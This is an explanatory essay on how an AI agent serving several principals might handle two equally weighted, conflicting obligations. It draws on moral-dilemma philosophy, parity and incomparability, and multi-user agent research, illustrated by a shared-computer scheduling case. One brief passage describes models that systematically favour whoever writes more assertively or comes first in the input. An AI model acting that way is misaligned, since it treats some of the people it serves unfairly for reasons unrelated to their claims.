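# What an AI agent should do when equally weighted obligations cannot both be met

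## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for people, such as booking a room, sending a message or starting a computation, as well as answering their questions. Today it is usually a large language model with access to software tools. Many agents work for more than one person. An agent that has taken on a task for each of two people may be able to complete only one, with no reason to prefer either person. Philosophers call the human versions of this problem moral dilemmas and have long argued over them, and criminal law has a doctrine of conflicting duties for some of them.

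In a hypothetical laboratory, an assistant of this kind schedules work on a single computer shared by Ana and Ben, two researchers of equal rank. In the morning, each asks for an analysis, and the assistant promises each of them results by 17:00. Each analysis takes three hours and needs the whole machine. Then an outage stops everything until 13:30, leaving three and a half hours for six hours of work. A half-finished analysis is worthless, and nobody in the laboratory has said whose work comes first. The assistant can still keep one promise, but it will break both unless it starts one of the analyses by 14:00.

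The details of the case rule out the easy solutions. If each run took ninety minutes, both would fit into the afternoon. If half an analysis were worth half as much as a whole one, the assistant could divide the time. If Ben could wait until 20:00, Ana could go first and nobody would lose anything. The assistant also did nothing wrong in promising, because with a working machine it could have served both people as long as the first run began by 11:00. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* separates conflicts that an agent brings on itself from conflicts that the world imposes, and its example of the first kind is someone who makes two promises knowing that they clash. An assistant that had overbooked the machine would have been at fault whomever it then served, but here the outage caused the conflict.

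### Who owes what to whom

The word "agent" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In philosophy an agent is anyone or anything that acts, while in economics it is someone to whom another party, the principal, has handed a task. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the economic sense from the textbook agent, which pursues the objective of one principal, to an agent with several users, each an independent principal with their own objectives. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that work for different people, defines a principal as the person, team or organisation that the agent works for and must answer to.

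A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom it can owe something. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, reserves the word for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Ana and Ben are principals, and so is the laboratory that runs the assistant. The agent does not work for the other people its decisions affect, but their interests still count. A decent assistant would therefore take some account of a journal editor waiting for Ana's results, even though she is not a principal.

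The assistant took on a *positive duty* to each researcher when it made its promises. A positive duty is an obligation to do something for someone, such as give aid. A *prohibition*, or negative duty, is an obligation not to do something, such as harm a person. An agent can usually respect any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, but positive duties take time and machinery, so fulfilling one can prevent the agent from fulfilling another. Philosophers also describe exceptions called "prohibition dilemmas", in which morality forbids every option open to the agent. The shared-machine case is not one of these, because nothing forbids running Ana's analysis, and the only objection to running it is that Ben's is left undone.

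Once the assistant has promised Ana a finished analysis by 17:00, she has a *claim*, meaning that the assistant owes the analysis to her in particular. Ben has a claim of the same kind. A third researcher who had been counting on spare machine time that afternoon would be disappointed, but she would have no claim, because the assistant had promised her nothing. The *unserved principal* is whichever of Ana and Ben does not get the machine.

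The problem remains even if software cannot owe anybody anything. Suppose the duties belong to the laboratory, which put the assistant in charge of the machine. The laboratory has promised two analyses for the same afternoon and can complete only one, so the assistant must still start one or the other.

The encyclopedia describes a moral conflict as one where the agent ought to do each of two actions, can do each of them, and cannot do both. If O means "ought", C means "can", and A and B stand for finishing Ana's analysis and finishing Ben's, then OA and OB, CA and CB, but not C(A and B). Many easily resolved conflicts fit that description, so a genuine dilemma also requires that neither duty outweighs the other. We call a conflict that meets all these conditions a *tie*.

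The closest parallel in the philosophical literature comes from Ruth Barcan Marcus. Nair, in *Moral Dilemmas*, adapts it as the case of an agent who has made two equally important promises and cannot keep both. He compares it with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between caring for his mother and joining the resistance, where the two options may be too different to rank. Ana's and Ben's claims, by contrast, are exactly alike. Ranking moral principles so that the higher always beats the lower would not resolve their conflict, because both of the assistant's duties come from the same principle, that one should keep one's promises. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

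### Three conflicts that are not ties

Quite small changes turn the shared-machine case into a conflict with an answer. A formula from Yang and colleagues helps to show where each change does its work. They describe the agent as choosing, from the actions that a policy permits, the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Each U measures how well the action serves one user, and each w is a priority weight that somebody outside the agent has assigned to that user. If a finished analysis scores 1, anything less scores 0, and Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, then running Ana's analysis totals 1 + 0 = 1 and running Ben's totals 0 + 1 = 1. Splitting the afternoon totals 0, as does delaying the choice until after 14:00. The formula eliminates the bad options but leaves two actions tied for first place.

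If a manager tells the assistant to run one job and an intern tells it to run another, the manager's higher rank settles the conflict. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a chief executive directs the agent to halt development of new models, and an engineer asks it to carry on and to post progress updates on a personal blog. They treat precedence as a hard constraint, so the policy excludes the engineer's request before any adding up begins. Developers' own documents also contain rankings. Anthropic, for example, gives Claude a rough order of trust, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy the model, then users. Ana and Ben are both users, so they have equal rank and this ordering doesn't settle their conflict.

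Or suppose that Ben asks the assistant to free up the machine by deleting Ana's data. His request conflicts with a prohibition, because the assistant must not destroy a colleague's work. Ben has a claim to a finished analysis, but asking for the deletion doesn't entitle him to it. The assistant should refuse, which still leaves it with two promises and one machine. In a similar case in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind, even though the friend owns it and wants it. These cases don't show that one type of duty always outweighs another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. D. Ross observed that a promise can be very important and the competing harm mild, and he thought that in most pairs of moral principles, either principle can outweigh the other.

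The last contrast changes only what is at stake. Suppose a doctor needs Ana's analysis to set a patient's dose that evening, while Ben wants his for a slide. Both promises still exist, but the U for Ana's run is now much larger than the U for Ben's, so the assistant should run hers. In Nair's starker version, a woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch sees a stranger drowning on her way there. She should break her promise and save the stranger.

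The formula is only a rough guide here. It treats what a person is owed as an amount of benefit, and a promise is not obviously that, since people make promises partly to bind themselves even if something slightly better turns up later. It also needs a common scale, which Sartre's young man arguably lacked. But it does show that in a tie, the assistant can know everything relevant about Ana and Ben, reason correctly, and still not have an answer.

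### Why the problem arises for AI agents

Receptionists, nurses and laboratory technicians also face equally weighted obligations that conflict, and they mostly manage. AI agents differ partly in how many people they serve. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an agent usually has several principals, including its developer, the organisation that deploys it and the end user. Any of them may have a claim on its behaviour. Settling their conflicts is partly a choice about whose interests come first, and no purely technical method can make that choice. The agent also cannot assume that someone has already made it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) notes that language models increasingly receive instructions that might conflict, with no explicit rule for which takes priority.

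The way developers build these models gives them no rule for arbitrating between Ana and Ben. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual training data put every instruction under a single "user" role. When two people address the same model, the software typically combines their messages under that role, with a name before each. Training then rewards the model for satisfying one objective. Yang and colleagues warn that, without such a rule, the model may favour whoever writes more assertively or whichever role appears more often, though a human technician might do the same.

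The technician does this once, in one laboratory. A widely used model meets the same sort of conflict in a great many conversations, and whatever inclines it towards one person in the first will probably incline it the same way in the rest. Suppose an assistant works in a thousand laboratories, each with a pair like Ana and Ben, and always serves the person whose message comes first in its input. No single choice looks objectionable, since somebody had to lose. Yet the person whose message comes second loses all thousand times, for a reason unrelated to what anyone was owed, and a colleague who notices the pattern can exploit it. Askell and colleagues describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and suggest that the model imagine a thousand different users sending the same message. They mainly have in mind requests that some people might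 misuse, but the idea applies at least as well to ties, where the individual case gives the agent no basis for choosing and the pattern may be the only thing left to assess.

### Reaching a decision and telling people about it

At 13:30, the assistant has half an hour and several ways to proceed. It could apply a *fixed tie-breaker*, a rule set in advance that settles conflicts by some feature such as order of arrival. *Randomization* means letting chance decide. It is a *fair lottery* when equal claims get equal chances, as in a coin toss between Ana and Ben. *Deferral* means putting the choice off or leaving the affected principals to settle it between themselves. *Escalation* means passing the choice to someone with authority over all the claims, here perhaps the head of the laboratory. (Machine-learning researchers usually use "learning to defer" to mean escalation.) *Disclosure* means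 telling the affected principals that a conflict exists, how it was settled and what was left undone.

*MPAC* deals with a related situation, in which each person has their own agent and no one has authority over all of them. Conflicts there must be settled by agreement between the principals, by a policy they accepted beforehand, or by an arbiter they have agreed on. The list does not include chance, but the principals could adopt a lottery as their policy.

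Randomization, deferral and escalation are all ways to reach a decision, but they take different amounts of time. A coin toss takes a moment. Asking Ana and Ben to sort it out, or writing to the head of the laboratory, uses some of the thirty minutes before 14:00, and the assistant needs another way to decide if no answer comes.

Disclosure can accompany any of the ways of deciding, but it cannot replace them. If the assistant tells both researchers at 13:30 that it cannot run both analyses, and does nothing else, the machine stands idle and both of them lose. An agent can also decide without disclosing. If the assistant tosses a fair coin, starts Ana's run and says nothing, Ben learns at 17:00 that he has no analysis. If it tosses the same coin but writes to him at 13:35, his claim still goes unmet, but he has time to look for another machine or ask for an extension. Askell and colleagues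 want Claude, by default, always to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

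## Whether both obligations still bind when only one can be met

Suppose the assistant runs Ana's analysis and writes to Ben at 13:35 to tell him so. Ben may answer that he had a promise too. Philosophers disagree about whether the assistant broke that promise or the outage cancelled it, although hardly any of them would leave the machine idle. Their dispute is about what the assistant still owes Ben, and whether he has a grievance or only bad luck. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) points out that the importance of this dispute depends on what "wrong" means. Whether an agent can be trapped into doing wrong matters a great deal if a wrong act is one that deserves blame or guilt, but much less if "wrong" means only that something remained undone.

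### The contradiction, line by line

The case against two binding obligations starts from logic. In the symbols used earlier, the assistant's position is OA, OB and not C(A and B). These three statements do not contradict one another. The contradictory of "the assistant ought to finish Ana's analysis" is "it is not the case that the assistant ought to finish it", which is not one of the three.

The contradiction appears when we add two principles that most people would accept without much thought. *Agglomeration* is the principle that an agent that ought to do each of two things ought to do both. *Ought implies can* is the principle that an agent has a duty to do something only if it is able to. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets out the argument in seven lines, given here in a slightly different order, with an arrow for "implies":

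1. OA (the assistant ought to finish Ana's analysis)
2. OB (it ought to finish Ben's)
3. not C(A and B) (it cannot finish both)
4. (OA and OB) → O(A and B) (agglomeration)
5. O(A and B) → C(A and B) (ought implies can)
6. O(A and B) (from lines 1, 2 and 4)
7. not O(A and B) (from lines 3 and 5)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Line 3 is a fact about the machine, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction must reject agglomeration, "ought implies can", or the claim that lines 1 and 2 are both true.

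The O in these lines stands for what the agent ought to do *all things considered*. W. D. Ross also spoke of *prima facie* duties, which carry weight but can be outweighed. Two prima facie duties can collide without contradiction, and everyone agrees that the assistant has two of them. The question is whether both are still duties all things considered.

### Each, but not both

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams rejects agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. He accepts that an agent who cannot do both has no duty to do both. But he observes that people in such conflicts think only that they ought to do *each* thing, and each is something they can do. The principle also fails for many other words. It may be prudent to do one thing and prudent to do another, yet imprudent to do both.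 Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

Logicians have found the same step suspicious. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) notes that ordinary deontic logic, the logic of "ought", lets us infer one impossible obligation from two inconsistent ones. One can quite reasonably hold that nobody ever has an impossible obligation and still accept that obligations conflict.

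On Williams's view, both promises still bind despite the outage. If the assistant serves Ana, it fails to do something it ought to have done for Ben, even if it chose by coin toss or has a good excuse.

The trouble is that ordinary reasoning needs agglomeration. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, takes an example from the philosopher John Horty. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service. Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. Plainly he ought to do alternative service, but to derive this in standard deontic logic one has to combine his two obligations first, and Williams has removed the rule for combining them. Beirlaen's remedy is to combine obligations only when the agent can meet them together:

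(OA and OB and C(A and B)) → O(A and B)

This fits the laboratory case fairly well. In the morning, while the machine works, the assistant ought to finish both analyses. Once the outage makes that impossible, the assistant no longer has a duty to finish both, but it still has a separate duty to finish each one. Beirlaen leaves the full logical system for later work, but the revision removes the most obvious problem with Williams's position.

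### Duties beyond what the agent can do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. J. Lemmon was among the early writers who treated moral dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". On this view, line 6 can stand. The assistant ought to finish both analyses by 17:00 but can't, so it will fail.

Cases in which agents deliberately make themselves unable to meet an obligation give this some support. Beirlaen discusses Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of Adams, who has to leave work by 4:30 to meet Brown at 5:00 but deliberately stays at his desk. If "ought" implies "can", Adams seems to have escaped his obligation by making it impossible to fulfil. The assistant could apparently do the same by waiting until after 14:00, when it can keep neither promise.

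A defender of the principle can reply with the version in Vranas's *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007), which ties what an agent ought to do at a given time to its ability and opportunity at that time. At 13:59 the assistant could still finish one analysis. If it lets 14:00 pass without finishing either, it has violated a duty it had while it could act, and its later inability is no excuse. Finishing both analyses is different, because the assistant could not have done that at any time after the outage. A duty to finish both also gives no guidance, since the assistant violates it equally whether it runs Ana's job, Ben's or neither.

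Opponents of dilemmas could press another argument harder than they usually do, because neither Williams's escape nor Lemmon's works against it. It relies on the principles that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and that whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is also obligatory. It doesn't use agglomeration or "ought implies can". Finishing Ben's analysis necessarily means not finishing Ana's, so if the assistant ought to finish Ben's, it ought not to finish Ana's. But it also ought to finish Ana's, which would make finishing Ana's both obligatory and forbidden. The argument is a problem for Lemmon, because McConnell lists him among the supporters of dilemmas who accept the second principle. He would therefore have to allow that one act can be both obligatory and forbidden, and the encyclopedia reports his remark that a logic of obligation which allows this has only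 truisms and paradoxes left.

A common reply is to reject the principle about what an act brings with it, and one reason to doubt that principle has nothing to do with dilemmas. Helping the victim of a robbery requires that a robbery took place, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have robbed him. Williams adds that the argument obscures the source of the conflict. The assistant has a duty to finish Ben's analysis, and an outage means that finishing it leaves Ana's undone, but nobody thinks the assistant has a duty to leave Ana's undone. Someone who holds that both obligations still bind could accept the principle for what follows from an act by logic alone and reject it for what follows because of an outage.

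Another, more technical response is to change the logic. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a theory that contained one would make every act obligatory. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) analyzes moral dilemmas using logics that block this inference, so that two conflicting obligations can both stand without making everything else obligatory. But this doesn't help the assistant at 13:30 decide which obligation to meet.

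### One or the other

The remaining possibility is that lines 1 and 2 are not both true. When one duty outweighs the other, this is easy to accept, because only the weightier one is a duty all things considered. In a tie neither outweighs the other, and it would be arbitrary to strike out Ana's and keep Ben's. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, strikes out both and puts a single duty in their place, the *disjunctive duty* to satisfy one or the other:

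O(A or B)

Michael Zimmerman defends the same answer, and Earl Conee also argues that genuine dilemmas are impossible. This answer is consistent with all the principles in the argument, because the assistant can finish one analysis or the other. If it runs Ana's, it has done everything it ought to have done, all things considered. It has disappointed Ben but hasn't wronged him. If it runs neither, it has failed in its duty.

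This matches what most people think about symmetrical rescues. Suppose identical twins are drowning, and a swimmer can reach either but not both. Few people would say she acted wrongly by saving one twin rather than the other. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a donor who can afford a meaningful gift to only one of several worthy charities.

The disjunctive duty is also more useful to an agent that asks for help. McConnell notes that people in apparent dilemmas seek advice, and that an adviser who believes in genuine dilemmas can tell them only that they ought to do each thing, which they already know. He explains this by saying that one duty does prevail and the person doesn't know which. That explanation can't apply to Ana and Ben, whose claims are exactly alike, but the assistant can still follow the advice "run either one, and start by 14:00."

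Conee argues that the answer must take this form. Vallentyne (1992) reconstructs the argument in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*: an obligatory act is one that the agent must perform to satisfy morality, and it occurs in all of the morally best lives that the agent could then lead. Two incompatible acts cannot occur in the same life, so they cannot both be obligatory. In the laboratory, some of the best available afternoons include Ana's analysis and others include Ben's. Neither analysis is in all of them, so neither is obligatory, but each afternoon includes one or the other.

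Vallentyne objects that the best available option may still not be good enough. He imagines a club whose rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. A member who has made two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever she does, yet the rules are coherent. It is therefore logically possible for an agent to have no permissible option. Whether morality resembles the club's rules is a moral question, and Conee assumes an answer to it.

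Vallentyne distinguishes two senses of "obligatory". In the strong sense, the act is permissible and every alternative is forbidden. In the weak sense, every alternative is forbidden, but the act itself may be forbidden too. Two incompatible acts can both be obligatory only in the weak sense, and only if everything the agent could do is forbidden. So anyone who thinks that the assistant has both duties, all things considered, must also think that it acts impermissibly whether it runs Ana's analysis or Ben's. That is a harsh verdict on an assistant that promised in good faith and lost its machine to an outage.

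It is less obviously harsh in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. As with the twins, the reasons for saving each child are equally strong. But the swimmer only fails to reach the other twin, whereas Sophie has to name a child to be killed. The encyclopedia classes hers as a prohibition dilemma, in which every option is prohibited, and some writers find "save one or the other" much less convincing there than when duties to help conflict. *Two types of moral dilemmas* (Vallentyne, 1989) likewise argues that the case against dilemmas is much stronger when obligations conflict than when every option is prohibited. Ana and Ben are in the position of the twins, so the disjunctive answer is at its most plausible for them.

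Alan Donagan also denied that an agent who has done nothing wrong can face a genuine dilemma, but he argued from the content of moral rules. He thought that the rules hold absolutely and that each contains unstated conditions, which account for the apparent exceptions. A promise of results by 17:00 might, for example, contain the condition "if the machine is working". In a tie, the condition is hard to word. If each promise lapses whenever the assistant cannot keep both, then both lapse and the assistant may go home at 13:30 without keeping either. The condition has to release the assistant from one promise without specifying which, which leaves the disjunctive duty to keep one or the other.

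Ben could still object that he was promised his own results, not "your analysis or Ana's", so the disjunctive duty seems to contain nothing that the assistant owes to him in particular. Brink's account allows a reply, because it describes the duty as satisfying one or the other of two prima facie obligations, and Ben's claim is one of them. His claim does not become a duty all things considered, but it remains, and it can explain why the assistant should treat him differently from a stranger after the choice.

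### What is left over

Philosophers call what remains of an unmet obligation *moral residue*. It includes regret or guilt, and the sense that one should apologise or repair the loss. Williams, who bases much of his case on it, says that after a hard choice the "ought" that the agent didn't act on can persist as regret, or lead the agent to try to "make it up" to the people whose claim they neglected. Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail, lies awake afterwards because he is certain of what he has done, not because he wonders whether he miscalculated. Williams objects that if the unmet obligation no longer existed, as some theories hold, Agamemnon would have no reason to lie awake.

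People who believe real dilemmas exist argue that guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong. In a real dilemma, they say, guilt would be appropriate whichever option the agent chose, so the agent does wrong either way.

McConnell replies that the argument assumes what it should prove. Some painful feeling is certainly appropriate, but it may be regret, which requires only that something good was lost or something bad happened. Remorse and guilt also involve the belief that one did wrong, and whether the agent did wrong is the question in dispute. The encyclopedia gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong.

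Apologies and repair don't prove wrongdoing either. Ross thought someone who rightly breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person who was relying on the promise. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who correctly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team and then encourages Belinda and gives her some tips, as any decent coach would. A person can even feel guilt without being at fault. In one of McConnell's later examples, a careful driver kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. The driver could not have seen the boy, but most people would be disturbed if the driver felt only ordinary regret.

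These replies answer the argument from guilt, but Williams has a better point about promises. Distress at causing pain might be a natural reaction with no moral thought behind it, but a person can regret breaking a promise only if they think promises matter. He calls such regret "a reassuring sign that an agent took his promises seriously". The laboratory case supports his point. The assistant can also be sorry for the third researcher, who had only hoped for spare machine time, but Ben has lost something it promised him. If the promise to Ben simply stopped binding at 13:30, his position would be the same as hers, which seems wrong.

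The disjunctive view can avoid this result if it keeps Ben's claim as a prima facie obligation with continuing effects. Williams doubts that Ross, who held something similar, was entitled to this, because it is unclear how a claim that failed to become a duty can still influence what the agent should do. Perhaps the best answer is that a promise gives its recipient more than one thing. Ben was to have the analysis, and he was also entitled to have the assistant take his reliance on it seriously. The outage made it impossible to deliver both his analysis and Ana's, but the assistant could still explain itself to Ben, or offer him the next free run if late results would still be useful.

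For a software agent, repair is the part of the residue that matters. We can ask the assistant to repair what it can without first deciding whether it can feel regret. Williams and his opponents would both ask this, and would disagree only about whether the repair makes up for a wrong. How and when the assistant should tell Ben is a separate question.

### Avoiding the conflict in advance

Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that moral dilemmas are real but do not show our moral rules to be inconsistent. Greenspan (1983) illustrates her view with a doctor who has two patients equally in need of attention. The doctor ought to save each, cannot save both, and isn't merely uncertain which to save. Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. "Keep your promises" passes this test because promises never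 conflict in some possible world. Williams gives the example of a man whose principles fail it, because he believes that he ought to avoid every blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting, and he could not act on both beliefs in any possible world.

Marcus's definition is useless as a guide to the choice at 13:30, because Ana and Ben don't live in a world where promises never conflict. The encyclopedia raises the same objection for defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' confidences and also be candid with the court. A lawyer whose client has just lied under oath isn't helped by knowing that in some other world clients never commit perjury. But the definition does affect the lesson that people draw afterwards. On R. M. Hare's view, as Williams describes it, a conflict shows that one of the agent's principles needs amending. If Marcus is right, the principle may be sound and the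 arrangements around it at fault.

In the same 1980 article, *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, Marcus concluded that people ought to conduct their lives and arrange their institutions so that such conflicts arise as seldom as possible. This is a *second-order duty*, a duty about one's other duties, and it applies before any conflict exists. Williams comes close to this view when he remarks that one may learn from a conflict that one ought not to get into situations of that kind.

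An agent can act on this duty when it accepts a commitment. Before promising Ben his results by 17:00, the assistant can check what it has already promised Ana and how much spare time would remain if something went wrong. It can offer Ben a later time. It can also make the promise conditional by telling both researchers in the morning that a long outage would leave time for only one analysis, and agreeing with them on what should happen then. If they agree, the outage no longer produces a tie, because neither has an unconditional claim. Some of the duty falls on the laboratory, which could buy a second machine or set a policy, and on the developers who decide how readily the assistant makes promises.

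How much of this is reasonable depends on what the agent could foresee, and an agent deployed in many places can foresee more than one technician can. Suppose an outage this long happens on one working day in fifty. In a single laboratory that takes two such bookings every day, it makes a promise impossible to keep about five times a year, and each time it comes as a surprise. Across a thousand such laboratories, it happens about twenty times a day. The developer can't know which laboratories will be affected tomorrow but can be nearly certain that some will be, so these conflicts are hard to call unforeseeable.

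The duty has limits. An assistant that accepted only one three-hour job a day would never have to choose between Ana and Ben, but it would leave the machine idle for most of the working day and turn away people it could nearly always have served. Williams argues that nobody can escape moral conflict by ceasing to care about the claims that produce it, and that not every conflict is the agent's fault.

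A failure to plan also does not excuse the agent from choosing well later. Donagan and McConnell set aside conflicts that people bring on themselves, because the earlier wrongdoing explains why every option is now bad. Thomas Hill insists that morality still requires such a person "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on". An assistant that carelessly overbooked the machine would owe both researchers an apology and would still have to start one of the analyses by 14:00.

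## How to tell a true tie from a close call

Ana's and Ben's claims are exactly alike because the example was set up that way. In real work, an agent that finds nothing to favour either of two obligations still has to judge whether it has missed something. If it declares a tie too readily, it may choose at random between a patient's dose and a colleague's slide, but if it never declares one, it will end up inventing reasons to prefer somebody.

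### Four reasons for finding no winner

The two obligations may have *equal* weight, as in the shared-machine case. This is rarer than it sounds, because the weights must match exactly.

Suppose instead that Ana's analysis will go into an application for a £50,000 research grant, while Ben's will be used to tell forty volunteers the results of a study they took part in. Someone could know all this, judge neither claim weightier, and still find it odd to call them exactly equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote about such cases of *incomparability*, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

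Ruth Chang thinks Raz was too quick to conclude that such options can't be compared. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called *parity*. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the more creative, and their gifts are too different to be equal, but she thinks we can still compare them. Her argument uses a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor because he is plainly more creative. Chang argues that one small change in one respect can't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. She concedes that this looks like the old puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but argues that her case works differently.

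Finally, the agent may be *uncertain*. Either one claim is weightier or the two are equal, but the agent doesn't know which. For example, the funder may have extended Ana's deadline in an email the assistant hasn't seen.

Two duties are tied, as defined earlier, when neither outweighs the other, whether they are equal, incomparable or on a par. Being uncertain which duty is stronger isn't enough to make them tied, because the agent may instead be facing a close call, in which one duty is a little stronger but the agent doesn't yet know which.

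### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test for exact equality. Suppose that a missed deadline would cost Ana £500 and Ben £500, and that nothing else affects the strength of their claims. Now add £5 to Ana's loss. Her claim is stronger than it was, and since it was level with Ben's, it is now stronger than his, by 505 to 500. Any improvement, however small, tips an exact balance. (A laboratory might sensibly ignore a difference of £5, but it would then be adopting a policy for near-ties.)

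Next, apply the test to the grant and the volunteers, and raise the grant from £50,000 to £50,100. Ana's claim is a shade stronger than before. Yet someone who couldn't choose between the claims a moment ago will probably be no closer to choosing now. If A is Ana's claim, A+ is her improved claim and B is Ben's, the argument runs:

1. A is neither stronger nor weaker than B.
2. A+ is stronger than A.
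3. A+ is not stronger than B.
4. So A and B are not equal, because if they were, A+ would be stronger than B.

Most discussions of the argument concern careers or prizes, but Chang notes that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements, which is the use an agent needs. She also insists that every comparison state the respect in which things are being compared. Here the agent is comparing the strength of claims, so the improvement has to strengthen a claim. If Ana's run would also produce a pretty chart that the assistant never promised her, her afternoon would go slightly better, but the assistant probably wouldn't owe her any more than before.

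Another version of the argument doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. It assumes that, for two very different careers, one dollar of salary can't turn the first from worse than the second into better. The first career is better with a high enough salary and worse with a low enough one, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If the careers were equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first one better and fifty cents less would make it worse. But those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption.

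### Ignorance and vagueness

The main objection is that the test may detect only an observer's inability to tell which claim is stronger. Suppose that Ana's claim has a strength of 40 and Ben's a strength of 45, but nobody can see these numbers. Adding a bonus of 0.1 to Ana's claim still leaves it weaker than Ben's, and an observer who couldn't rank the claims before still can't. The claims therefore look incomparable, even though Ben's is stronger.

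Chang calls this objection simple but powerful, and answers it with an example. She imagines that you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still no better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so you don't seem to have missed a hidden fact. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that the memory of the coffee might fade before one got to the tea, so she adds an example of two dresses seen side by side. The reply works fairly well for tastes. But as she acknowledges, a sceptic can accept it there and still reject it in the cases that matter more, where nobody has such authority. The assistant certainly has none over how a grant compares with a duty to volunteers.

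A related objection appeals to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. John Broome and others think "better than" has borderline cases too. On Raz's view, the statements that Ana's claim is stronger, that Ben's is stronger, and that they are equal are all false. On the vagueness view, none of them is definitely true or false. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test can't tell these two situations apart.

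Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that people can settle a vague question by decree. If we stipulate that a borderline man counts as bald, no question remains. But if a teacher who can't rank two very different finger paintings stipulates that Timmy's is more beautiful than Tommy's, the question of how they compare is still open. Defenders of vagueness have tried to explain this remaining question by the anxiety that comes with high stakes, which is hard to believe in the case of finger paintings. The dispute continues, and many who write on the subject favor the vagueness view.

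The assistant can act without knowing whether the claims are equal, on a par or incomparable. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so the assistant may run either analysis in all three cases. Chang thinks a justified choice also needs some positive relation between the options, which parity supplies and incomparability doesn't. But on any view, running either analysis is better than leaving the machine idle.

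### Why the diagnosis matters

How the agent should use its half-hour depends mostly on whether it is uncertain about the facts. If the funder may have moved Ana's deadline, two minutes spent looking for the email could settle the matter. If the claims are equal and the agent already knows everything relevant, more searching only uses up time. If the claims are incomparable, a new fact can decide between them only if it is important enough.

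An agent that scores its options with a weighted sum, like the formula in the first section, will miss this. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built as optimisers cannot identify incommensurable options, his term for options that are neither ranked nor equal. A single score can only put one option above the other or make them equal. Listing every option that no other beats on all counts doesn't help either, because the list includes both equal and incommensurable options. A model's 50/50 split between two actions is also inconclusive, since it could come from equality, incommensurability or ignorance.

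Wang suggests scoring each option several times, with slightly different but equally defensible weights, and checking whether the scores agree. He doesn't test the idea, but a small example shows how it would work. Suppose Ana's run scores 6 for research funding and 3 for duties to volunteers, while Ben's scores 3 and 6. One set of weights counts funding at 60% and volunteers at 40%, and the other reverses them.

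| | Ana's run | Ben's run | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding 60%, volunteers 40% | 4.8 | 4.2 | Ana |
| Funding 40%, volunteers 60% | 4.2 | 4.8 | Ben |
| Same weights as the first row, Ana's funding score raised to 6.2 | 4.92 | 4.2 | Ana |
| Same weights as the second row, Ana's funding score raised to 6.2 | 4.28 | 4.8 | Ben |

The two sets of weights put different people ahead, even after the small improvement. Ana's funding score would have to rise above 7.5 for her to lead under both. A single 50/50 weighting would have scored the original runs level at 4.5, then put Ana ahead by 4.6 to 4.5 after the improvement, making the tiny bonus look decisive. If the two claims were identical, however, every set of weights would give a draw, and any bonus for Ana would put her ahead under all of them.

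The method depends on someone choosing which weights are defensible. If the range of weights is too narrow, hard choices will look easy, and if it is too wide, nearly everything will look like a tie. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par already distorts values, and becomes misalignment when machines act on it at scale. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people.

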